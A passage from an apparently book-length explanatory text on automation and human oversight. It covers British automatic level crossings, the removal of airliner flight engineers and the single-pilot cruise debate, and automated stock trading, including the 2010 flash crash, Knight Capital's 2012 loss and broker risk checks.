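Gibbens recommended keeping automatic crossings and converting others faster, so that the public would get used to them. He judged them "reasonably safe", which is easier to defend than saying they were as safe as manned crossings. Each conversion cost at least about £7,850 and saved between £900 and £3,500 a year, so it could pay for itself in two to nine years. A bridge would have separated the road from the railway, as the viaduct did in Manhattan, but would have cost at least £100,000. Gibbens argued that the same money might save more lives if spent on a dangerous bend in a road.

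He wanted the warning extended from 24 to 32 seconds, and the barriers kept down if a second train was close behind the first. Drivers whose vehicles could not cross at 10 mph would have to telephone first, and a large new sign would tell them so. Even with 32 seconds' warning, the Hixon transporter would have needed to go nearly 4 mph to clear the crossing in time, so the safety of loads like that one would still depend mainly on the telephone call.

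The inquiry also considered restoring the keeper's check by machine. Detectors would check the crossing for vehicles, and the signals would let the train through only if the detectors found none. The road would then be closed for at least 84 seconds for a fast train, compared with 43 under the new timing, and up to 237 seconds for a slow one. Each crossing would cost about £30,000. Gibbens rejected the idea because it would remove nearly all the benefit to road traffic and, he expected, stop most conversions.

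One of his assessors, Granville Berry, disagreed. He wanted the railways to adopt detectors as soon as a method proved satisfactory. Until then, he wanted them to convert only manned crossings that had no interlock and leave keepers at the others.

The minister, Richard Marsh, accepted the main recommendations in July 1968. According to Hansard (1968), he also promised that attendants already posted at automatic crossings would stay until engineers had fixed the second-train problem, even though the crossings were designed to work without them.

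By November, engineers had changed the second-train timing at 23 crossings. Marsh expected more than half to be converted by the middle of 1969, and he hoped to have the longer warning at all but the most complex crossings by the end of that year. Hansard also records that every order for a special load since the crash had required someone with the load to telephone the signalman.

### British level crossings today

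Automatic half-barriers and user-worked crossings, where people usually open the gates themselves, still have the highest risk of a train hitting a vehicle, according to *Level crossings*, the strategy of the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail safety regulator. The main lines had 404 half-barrier crossings in May 2025, about 7 percent of all their crossings. Half-barriers accounted for 23 of the 67 collisions with vehicles in the ten years to March 2023.

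A fair comparison depends on how many crossings there are of each type, and one of ORR's counts appears to be wrong. The strategy lists 44 crossings where a signaller checks the road by closed-circuit television (CCTV), but its figures add up to 400 fewer than the stated total of 5,453. The correct figure is almost certainly 444, and using 44 would make these crossings look like the deadliest in the country.

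| Type of crossing | Number | Deaths in ten years | Deaths per 100 crossings | Vehicle collisions | Collisions per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic half-barrier | 404 | 11 | 2.7 | 23 | 5.7 |
| Barriers checked by CCTV | 444 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Other manually controlled barriers | 156 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Barriers with obstacle detection | 136 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User-worked with telephone | 1,514 | 7 | 0.5 | 18 | 1.2 |
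| Footpath without warning lights | 1,798 | 34 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, with no gates or barriers | 33 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 27 |

The death counts exclude suicides and people on trains. The rates divide events from 2013 to 2023 by the number of crossings in 2025, so they are too high for any type of crossing that had become less common by 2025. They also don't adjust for traffic. A user-worked crossing may serve a single farm, while a half-barrier may stand on a busy road, so the farm crossing could be more dangerous each time somebody uses it.

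Half-barriers had about three times as many deaths per crossing as barriers checked by CCTV, and about six times as many collisions with vehicles. Differences in traffic could account for some of this, as in the Netherlands. But a half-barrier cannot check that the road is clear before a train comes through. At a CCTV crossing, the signaller uses cameras to make this check before letting the train through, so the railway no longer needs a keeper beside the tracks to do it.

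At barrier crossings with obstacle detection, a machine makes the same check. Once the barriers close, equipment scans the space between them. If it finds a person or a vehicle, the signals stay at danger and the train has to stop. This is essentially the system that Gibbens turned down and Berry wanted to wait for.

ORR's figures show no deaths or vehicle collisions at these crossings over the ten years. If all 136 had been open the whole time, we would expect about one death at the rate for CCTV crossings, so having none is not much evidence that obstacle detection is safer than a signaller. At the rate for half-barrier crossings, we would expect nearly eight vehicle collisions, so having none is fairly good evidence that obstacle detection is safer than a half-barrier. That evidence is weaker if many of the 136 opened late in the decade or have less traffic than half-barrier crossings.

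ORR wants railways to consider closing a crossing before they consider other ways to reduce its risk. Half-barriers still give drivers a short wait, the advantage that persuaded the ministry in the 1950s. Network Rail, which owns the main lines, is testing extra equipment to deter people from weaving around the barriers.

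## The third crew member in airliner cockpits, and the second

From 1948, American airlines had to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots on their largest aircraft. In 1965 regulators stopped using an aircraft's weight to set crew size on new types, and two-person crews gradually became normal. Airliners still need two pilots, although manufacturers want to let one sleep during the cruise while the other flies.

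### The 80,000-pound rule

In June 1947, after a series of accidents to four-engine airliners, President Harry Truman appointed a board to investigate air safety. On its advice the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules for American airlines, held hearings on whether two pilots were enough. According to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), the pilots' and engineers' unions wanted a third crew member because traffic, radio work and complicated aircraft were tiring pilots out. Most manufacturers and airlines replied that engineers had mainly made repairs at remote airfields and managed fuel and engine power, work that domestic flights no longer needed. Only Eastern and TWA, which had already committed to an aircraft with an engineer's station, favoured adding a third crew member.

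The Civil Aeronautics Board sided with the unions. Its original rule, *Additional Flight Crew Complement for Domestic Scheduled Air Carriers* (14 April 1948), required any airliner certificated to take off at more than 80,000 pounds to carry a licensed flight engineer from December that year. Officials could also require one on aircraft of more than 30,000 pounds if the design or the type of flight made it necessary.

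American Airlines, supported by several other airlines, asked the Civil Aeronautics Board to suspend the rule for the Douglas DC-6 pending scientific studies. The Board refused in October in *Additional Crew Complement Requirements* (1948), but limited the rule to four-engine aircraft, of which only three types were then in production. It reasoned that these aircraft had so many instruments and controls that two pilots might sometimes be unable to do everything. An engineer could take over the mechanical work while the pilots flew on instruments, and could deal with a fire without either pilot leaving their seat. The Board thought an engineer would help even on an aircraft with no engineer's station, where the engineer would have to ride in a spare seat.

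The Board declined to list the engineer's duties, leaving them to each airline. It also promised to change the rule if anyone built a large aircraft simple enough to fly without an engineer.

Designers eventually did this by automating or simplifying the systems on the engineer's panel and moving the remaining controls within reach of both pilots.

| What the engineer did | What took over |
|---|---|
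| Set and watched engine power | Automatic throttles and, later, electronic engine controls |
| Managed fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure | Simpler systems and automatic controllers, with a few switches for the pilots |
| Watched the gauges for faults | Warning panels and, later, screens that identify the fault |
| Worked through emergency procedures | One of the pilots, using a checklist |
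| Made repairs and reported faults | Mechanics on the ground |
| Looked out for other aircraft | The two pilots, air traffic control and, later, collision warning equipment |
| Checked what the pilots were doing | The other pilot |

The last four rows replaced one person with other people, at least in part. Removing the engineer therefore made the second pilot more important.

### From weight to workload

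By 1964 the Board had concluded that crew size should depend on how complicated an aircraft was to operate and how much work that created. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, changed the rule in April 1965. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 121.387 Flight engineer* (1965), aircraft types certificated from the start of 1964 needed an engineer only if a crew workload test showed that they did.

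The FAA dropped the 80,000-pound rule only for new aircraft types, though McLucas and colleagues write that it "eliminated" the rule. Older types above that weight still needed an engineer, and the requirement remains in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.387 Flight engineer* (2024). Britain did much the same in 1896, when it freed light cars from the walking attendant but kept the old rules for heavy engines.

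The FAA approved the twin-engine DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967, but pilots at United Air Lines wanted a third crew member on the 737. Federal arbitrators decided in 1970 that two crew members should eventually be enough but that a third would make the aircraft safer while it was new. They required three for the length of the next union contract, and other airlines followed.

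Later arbitrators looked at where each airline flew. In 1971, one arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two pilots because it flew in good weather with little traffic, but in 1973 another required three at Wien, whose conditions were more like United's. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two. The pilots accepted two when the strike ended in 1979, which left United and Western as the only American airlines with three people in a 737 cockpit.

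Jobs were at stake as well as safety. Pilots and engineers had fought over who should occupy the third seat, and in 1961 federal mediators settled one dispute in the pilots' favour. In *So You Want To Be A Flight Engineer?*, a trade column sympathetic to the engineers, Prentice (2001) accuses the pilots' union and the airlines of working together to get rid of them. McLucas and colleagues thought both sides in the later dispute were sincere about safety, but noticed that pilots tended to trust whatever crew size they were used to.

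### How a workload test works

The manufacturer proposes a crew size and has to show that it is large enough. FAA rules list six functions to consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the aircraft's systems and making command decisions. The FAA then accepts or rejects the proposal. It maintained that it had no power to make a manufacturer test a different crew size, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, disagreed.

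The main way to measure workload on paper is a time-line analysis. Engineers list every action a pilot must take in each phase of flight and compare the time these actions take with the time available. If the actions in one minute of a descent take 45 seconds, the workload for that minute is 75 percent. If the next minute requires 66 seconds of work, the figure is 110 percent and the pilot falls behind. ALPA complained that the manufacturer Douglas averaged these figures, which could hide such a peak. The method also leaves out thinking and worrying, because it counts only observable actions.

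Flight tests come next. For the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with a more automated cockpit, the test programme took more than 1,000 hours, and FAA staff took part in 40 percent of it. In the part most like airline work, Douglas and FAA pilots flew ordinary routes three days in a row, by day and night, in busy airspace and whatever weather they met. They worked close to the legal limits on duty hours and dealt with equipment failures, simulated emergencies and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. Observers took notes, cameras recorded the cockpit, and the pilots rated their own workload. All the evaluators agreed that two people could fly the aircraft safely.

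ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors on these flights even though the workload never became high. It also objected that the FAA had used test pilots rather than ordinary airline pilots, and wanted two-person and three-person crews to fly the same difficult flights in a simulator. McLucas and colleagues rejected this comparison, arguing that differences in training, personality and procedures would obscure any effect of crew size. If they were right, the FAA could not directly measure what it was giving up by approving two-person crews.

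The test instead compared new aircraft with earlier ones. Douglas compared the DC-9-80 with the DC-9-50, and Boeing planned to compare its new 757 and 767 with the 737. Such comparisons can show that a new cockpit is no busier than one the FAA has already accepted, but not that the earlier cockpit had enough people. The results also depend on the automation working. Pilots testified that airlines often sent out aircraft with several items out of order, including equipment that had helped justify the smaller crew. McLucas and colleagues recommended testing combinations of such failures before approving a crew size.

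### The 1981 task force

The FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement to set up a task force averted an ALPA walkout the following March. President Ronald Reagan gave the task force 120 days to review the decision and say whether two people could safely fly the coming generation of jets. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the task force, and its other two members were Fred Drinkwater of NASA and General Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

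Their staff compiled a list of 230 accidents to American passenger jets on scheduled flights from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971 to 1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
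| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The difference in the top row is the only one that McLucas and colleagues found statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for two-person crews than it looks. Most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which an engineer could neither cause nor prevent.

Crew-related accidents are more relevant. Two-person crews had 16 percent fewer of them per departure but 65 percent more per hour, because their flights were shorter, averaging about 55 minutes compared with an hour and 50 minutes for three-person crews (2.86 ÷ 3.09 ≈ 0.93 hours and 6.28 ÷ 3.47 ≈ 1.81 hours). Departures are probably the better measure of exposure, since crew-related accidents happened mostly during takeoff and landing.

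The comparison also rested on few accidents, with the published rates and totals implying about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The aircraft also differed in much more than crew size, since the three-person group included all the wide-body jets. The accident files could not settle the matter, because none of the investigators had considered whether crew size played a part.

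Earlier studies were no better. The FAA had reported a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents unrelated to the crew. McLucas and colleagues found that the FAA had applied its own criteria inconsistently. When they applied the criteria properly, they excluded another 50 accidents, and two-person crews had a slightly higher accident rate, though not significantly so.

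Some evidence favoured keeping the engineer. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In 37 percent of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first. That is about the share one would expect if all three were equally good at looking out, though one of the pilots might have seen it a moment later. But accident investigators had studied 12 approaches by three-person crews that ended in accidents, and the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two.

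The task force concluded unanimously that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the same to be true of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to testing. Its figures did not fully support its statement that two-person crews were "at least as safe", because a moderate difference in either direction would not have shown up in them. Its claim that nobody had shown a benefit from the engineer was better supported, since there had been more than 19 million departures without one.

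Airlines later replaced their three-person aircraft with types designed for two, and flying became much safer over the following decades. That record rules out a large overall increase in danger. But better engines, training and warning equipment contributed to the improvement, so the record can't show whether an engineer would have prevented some of the accidents that still happened.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

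Even with a full cockpit, sometimes nobody was watching the instruments. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami with two pilots, a flight engineer and an off-duty maintenance specialist in the cockpit. The green light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and flew west over the Everglades while they investigated.

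The captain and first officer struggled with the light fitting. The captain sent the engineer into a compartment below the cockpit to look at the wheel, and the maintenance specialist later joined him. Somebody had probably nudged the control column, which switched off the part of the autopilot that held the altitude, and the aircraft began to descend gently. A chime sounded at the engineer's station when the aircraft had lost 250 feet, but nobody reacted. An air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet and asked how things were coming along, without mentioning the altitude. The first officer noticed something was wrong only seconds before the aircraft hit the swamp. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died. The wheel had been down all along, and the bulbs had burnt out.

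The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. The third crew member did not help because he was working on the same problem as the other two. A rule about crew size could not prevent this, but assigning one pilot only to fly might have. Airlines later taught crews to divide the work this way. From the mid-1970s, American airliners also had to carry an alarm that sounds when the aircraft gets too close to the ground, even if no one is watching the altimeter.

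### A second person in the cockpit after Germanwings

The FAA's workload test could justify removing the engineer but not the second pilot, because a separate rule requires at least two pilots on large airliners. European rules likewise require two pilots on any passenger jet. After a Germanwings Airbus crashed in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, regulators asked airlines to keep two people in the cockpit whenever a pilot left.

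The captain of that flight had left the cockpit, probably to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that at least two crew members, one of them a pilot, be in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. The attendant could not fly the aircraft but could open the door or call for help.

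In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. It said its review had found that the practice did not improve safety and kept the cockpit door open longer and more often, giving an attacker more chances to get in. Pilots' groups had raised similar objections, and added that airlines screened cabin crew less thoroughly than pilots. Deliberate crashes are so rare that two years without another one could not show whether the attendant made any difference, so regulators and airlines relied on judgement both in adopting the practice and in relaxing it.

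### One pilot awake during the cruise

On long flights, airlines now carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed doing without some of them. In what the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would sleep for part of the cruise while the other flew alone with the autopilot on.

Manufacturers argue that existing automation makes this possible, with some new equipment and training. AviTrader (2023) named the Airbus A350, and possibly the Boeing 787 and 777X, as suitable because they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification. Pilots already fly alone at times, when the other pilot goes to the toilet or naps in the cockpit, which European rules allow for up to 45 minutes.

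EASA commissioned a group of research institutes led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study the proposal. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared what could go wrong during a cruise with one pilot and with two. They drew on a survey of pilots and on experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, in which one pilot was away for up to two and a half hours.

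Pilots struggled to stay alert when flying alone. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those at the controls were bored throughout. People have long found it hard to stay alert while watching a reliable machine, but a pilot flying alone also has nobody to talk to and nobody to notice if they doze off.

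A sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for one in the next seat. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the pilots in the simulator thought it unrealistic to expect a newly woken pilot to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before lack of oxygen left them unable to act. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but that pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

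Rutten and colleagues also looked for ways to detect when the pilot flying became ill. An older simulator study suggests that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. Eye trackers and other sensors were not yet as reliable as a colleague, and a system that relies on odd control inputs may take a long time to detect a problem in cruise, when pilots make few inputs. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, much as European guidance already suggests when one pilot naps in the cockpit. But the attendant might miss a pilot who was confused though still conscious, and cargo flights have no attendants.

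No one had also found a replacement for one pilot checking the other's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot came back. Toilet breaks were another obstacle, because a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, and healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not claim to have shown that the proposal was dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so they could not judge how well the systems would work. At least one of the experiments also had few participants. But the manufacturers are asking for an exception to a rule with a very good safety record, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

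Rutten and colleagues also doubted the savings. They expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training but to gain little unless regulators let pilots work longer hours as well.

### The argument over the second pilot, and the position in 2026

Pilots' unions oppose the idea outright. ALPA argues that two pilots sitting side by side can coordinate through gestures as well as words, and that one can take over at once if the other falls ill. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN aviation agency's assembly that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. A union white paper on Cleared to Dream, an ALPA website, estimates that 99.9994 percent of the malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not lead to an accident, and puts the number of successful interventions at 50 million. Those figures show that crews are very good at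 handling faults, but not how many of those faults one pilot would have handled alone, because airliners have had at least two pilots throughout.

ALPA made similar warnings about removing the flight engineer, but any resulting harm was too small to detect in the accident record. Its current claims are therefore worth examining carefully, though the two changes are not equivalent. Removing the engineer still left two pilots, so each could catch the other's mistakes and land the aircraft if the other collapsed. When one pilot is asleep, nobody is checking the other's work, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up before taking over.

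In response to the study, EASA said the cockpit would have to change before it considered the idea further. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to prove it first on flights with two pilots. This staged withdrawal would avoid relying on the new equipment before anyone knew how well it worked. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that manufacturers are already working on the technology. EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

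The two-pilot rule for airliners was still in force at the end of 2026. In December, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep it. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson says that "one pilot means no backup" and calls the proposal to relax the rule cost-cutting.

Meanwhile, American regulators began requiring a second pilot again on some smaller jets. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules for flying them alone (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). By October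 the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flying. One option is for the FAA to approve it through a supplemental type certificate, which the agency issues for modified aircraft designs (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

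## Stock trading after people stopped handling each order

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trades in the stocks listed there. By 2009 the exchange's computers filled small orders in an average of 0.7 seconds, too fast for a person to check them first. Regulators and exchanges now rely mainly on automatic limits, many of which they added after a crash in 2010. In 2012 staff at the trading firm Knight Capital saw a problem but took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

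### The keyboard rule and the specialist

Nasdaq began in 1971 as a network of screens that showed dealers' prices, and brokers traded at those prices by telephone. Nasdaq first offered electronic execution in 1984, for orders of under 1,000 shares in 25 stocks, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy wired a Nasdaq terminal to a computer that chose trades and submitted them by itself. A Nasdaq official objected that traders had to enter all orders through the keyboard, and gave Peterffy a week to comply. His engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported this story, and Peterffy told Connecticut Public (2015) much the same one. Both versions seem to rest on his memory, so the exact wording of the rule is uncertain.

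As Peterffy describes it, the rule required a keyboard but did not specify who had to press the keys. If Nasdaq wanted a person to look at each order, the rule did not ensure that. Nasdaq later banned most automatic updating of dealers' quotes, mainly because the stream of changes strained its network.

On the NYSE, each stock had a specialist, a trader who ran its auction and matched buyers with sellers. When there were no buyers or no sellers, the specialist traded with their firm's money. A specialist could notice an absurd order or slow the trading down. Until 2003, specialists also published the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange had little reason to replace them, because floor traders and specialists owned it. The SEC Historical Society says they favoured new technology as long as it didn't change existing arrangements.

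### From ten seconds to less than one

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, removed a legal protection that had made manual trading easier to sustain. It never ordered the NYSE to remove its specialists.

Suppose the NYSE showed shares for sale at $20.00 while an electronic market offered them at $20.01. Under the old rules, the electronic market generally could not sell at its price while the NYSE was showing a lower one. A buyer might therefore have to wait for someone on the floor to respond, and by then the $20.00 offer could be gone. Regulation NMS, the 2005 rules, protected only prices at which a computer could trade immediately. The NYSE could have kept trading by hand, but other markets could then have ignored its prices.

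The exchange responded with its Hybrid Market, which it extended to its stocks in groups between October 2006 and January 2007. The SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* describes a system in which orders could trade automatically and specialists could use their own algorithms. When a stock's price moved too sharply, "liquidity replenishment points" interrupted automatic trading in it so that people on the floor could find more buyers or sellers.

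The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how quickly trading changed.

| Stocks listed on the NYSE | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fill a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |
| Share of trading done on the NYSE | 79.1% | 25.1% |

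The first and last rows compare January 2005 with October 2009.

Over a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades is about 940 a second. If each trade had needed ten seconds of somebody's attention, the markets would have needed about 9,400 people working without a break. The same calculation gives about 1,200 people for 2005.

### Dearer trades and more accurate prices

*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that with the Hybrid Market, the time to execute an order at the market price fell from ten seconds to less than one. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened. This made immediate trading more expensive, because investors who want to trade at once pay the spread.

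Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spread to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $20.01 and news arrives that makes them worth $20.05. A fast trader can buy them before the dealer changes the price, and the dealer loses four cents a share. Dealers cover such losses by charging everyone a wider spread. But prices also moved less for reasons unrelated to a company's value. The exchange introduced the system in stages, which helps to separate its effects from other changes in the market at the time.

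Some automation made trading cheaper. Hendershott found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* that spreads on large companies' stocks narrowed when the NYSE began publishing quotes automatically in 2003 instead of having specialists do it by hand. Automatic quotes gave all traders fresher information, while automatic execution made it easier to take advantage of a dealer who was slow to react. Neither result is much evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

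### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash of May 6, 2010, began in E-Mini futures, contracts that let traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. Then a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

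| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini steadies, but many individual stocks keep falling |
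| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back near their earlier prices |

The algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading by others rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, its target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 4,500. High-speed firms bought many of its contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new long-term buyers had appeared.

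The same fund company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that factored in price and time. In that sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. By 2:45 on 6 May, the company's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term sellers as a group had sold more than 80,000. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, though economists dispute how much those orders contributed to the crash.

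The last part of the fall happened too fast for anyone to assess and stop it. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the futures exchange's parent company, told the Senate that month that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second before the automatic pause. A person needs about half that time just to press a button in response to an expected signal. The pause stopped everyone's trading at once and gave buyers time to return.

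In the stock market, each firm's system stopped separately. Many were designed to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. They then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their stocks.

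A firm that paused trading protected itself, but the market stayed open with fewer buyers. The fail-safe barriers at Hixon had a similar weakness, because they protected road users but not trains.

Some orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers posted because the rules required them always to offer a price. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent above or below the 2:40 price. They let the sale of a $50 share for $25 stand, because that price was only 50 percent away. Still, more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

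In *Blended Automation*, a study of the NYSE from 2003 to 2012, Beunza and Millo (2015) argue that keeping floor traders alongside the algorithms made the exchange more resilient in the crash. This is plausible, since the exchange could slow trading while people looked for buyers. But the study is qualitative, and one crash cannot establish how much the floor traders helped. Slowing trading on one exchange may also send impatient sellers to others with even fewer buyers.

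### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed stocks. In July 2012 it was preparing its systems for a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the errors that followed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician copied new code to seven servers but missed an eighth. That server still had old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

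Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails warning of the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

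Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and exceeding it did not stop the orders. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

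Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. But Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and its staff tried to diagnose the problem first.

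The people supervising this human-on-the-loop arrangement were awake and had noticed something wrong. They needed a quick way to recognise that the trading was out of control, and clear instructions to stop it before they understood why. A second technician checking the installation could also have prevented the episode, and would have had days rather than seconds to do it.

### Checking an order before it leaves the firm

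Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which was intended to prevent this. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits set by the broker, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates.

Suppose a broker gives a customer $3 million of credit, and the customer's positions and open orders already use $2.2 million of it. The customer's program sends an order to buy 30,000 shares at $50.10 when the market price is $50.00.

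| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5 percent of the market | 0.2 percent above | Pass |
| Order value | $2 million | $1,503,000 | Pass |
| Total credit used | $3 million | $3,703,000 | Reject |

The broker's computer rejects an order that exceeds the customer's limit before it reaches the exchange. A risk manager can raise the limit, but if nobody is at the desk, the order stays blocked, so the check works as an interlock.

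Similar checks would have stopped Knight's faulty orders almost immediately. If a customer wanted 500 shares and Knight had already bought 500, a program comparing the two numbers would have blocked the next order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds), so a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have taken effect in about a second.

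Such checks can still be too loose or leave the decision to someone in a hurry. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it but let the trader submit the rest by dismissing a pop-up list of warnings without reading them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup's trading business about £62 million.

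### Price bands, halts and kill switches

A broker's checks cannot prevent a crash in which each firm's orders look reasonable on their own, so exchanges use limits that apply to everyone.

Price bands prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either side of the average over the previous five minutes, and it is wider near the close. If the average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50, so trades at a penny a share, like those of 2010, would be impossible. When the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

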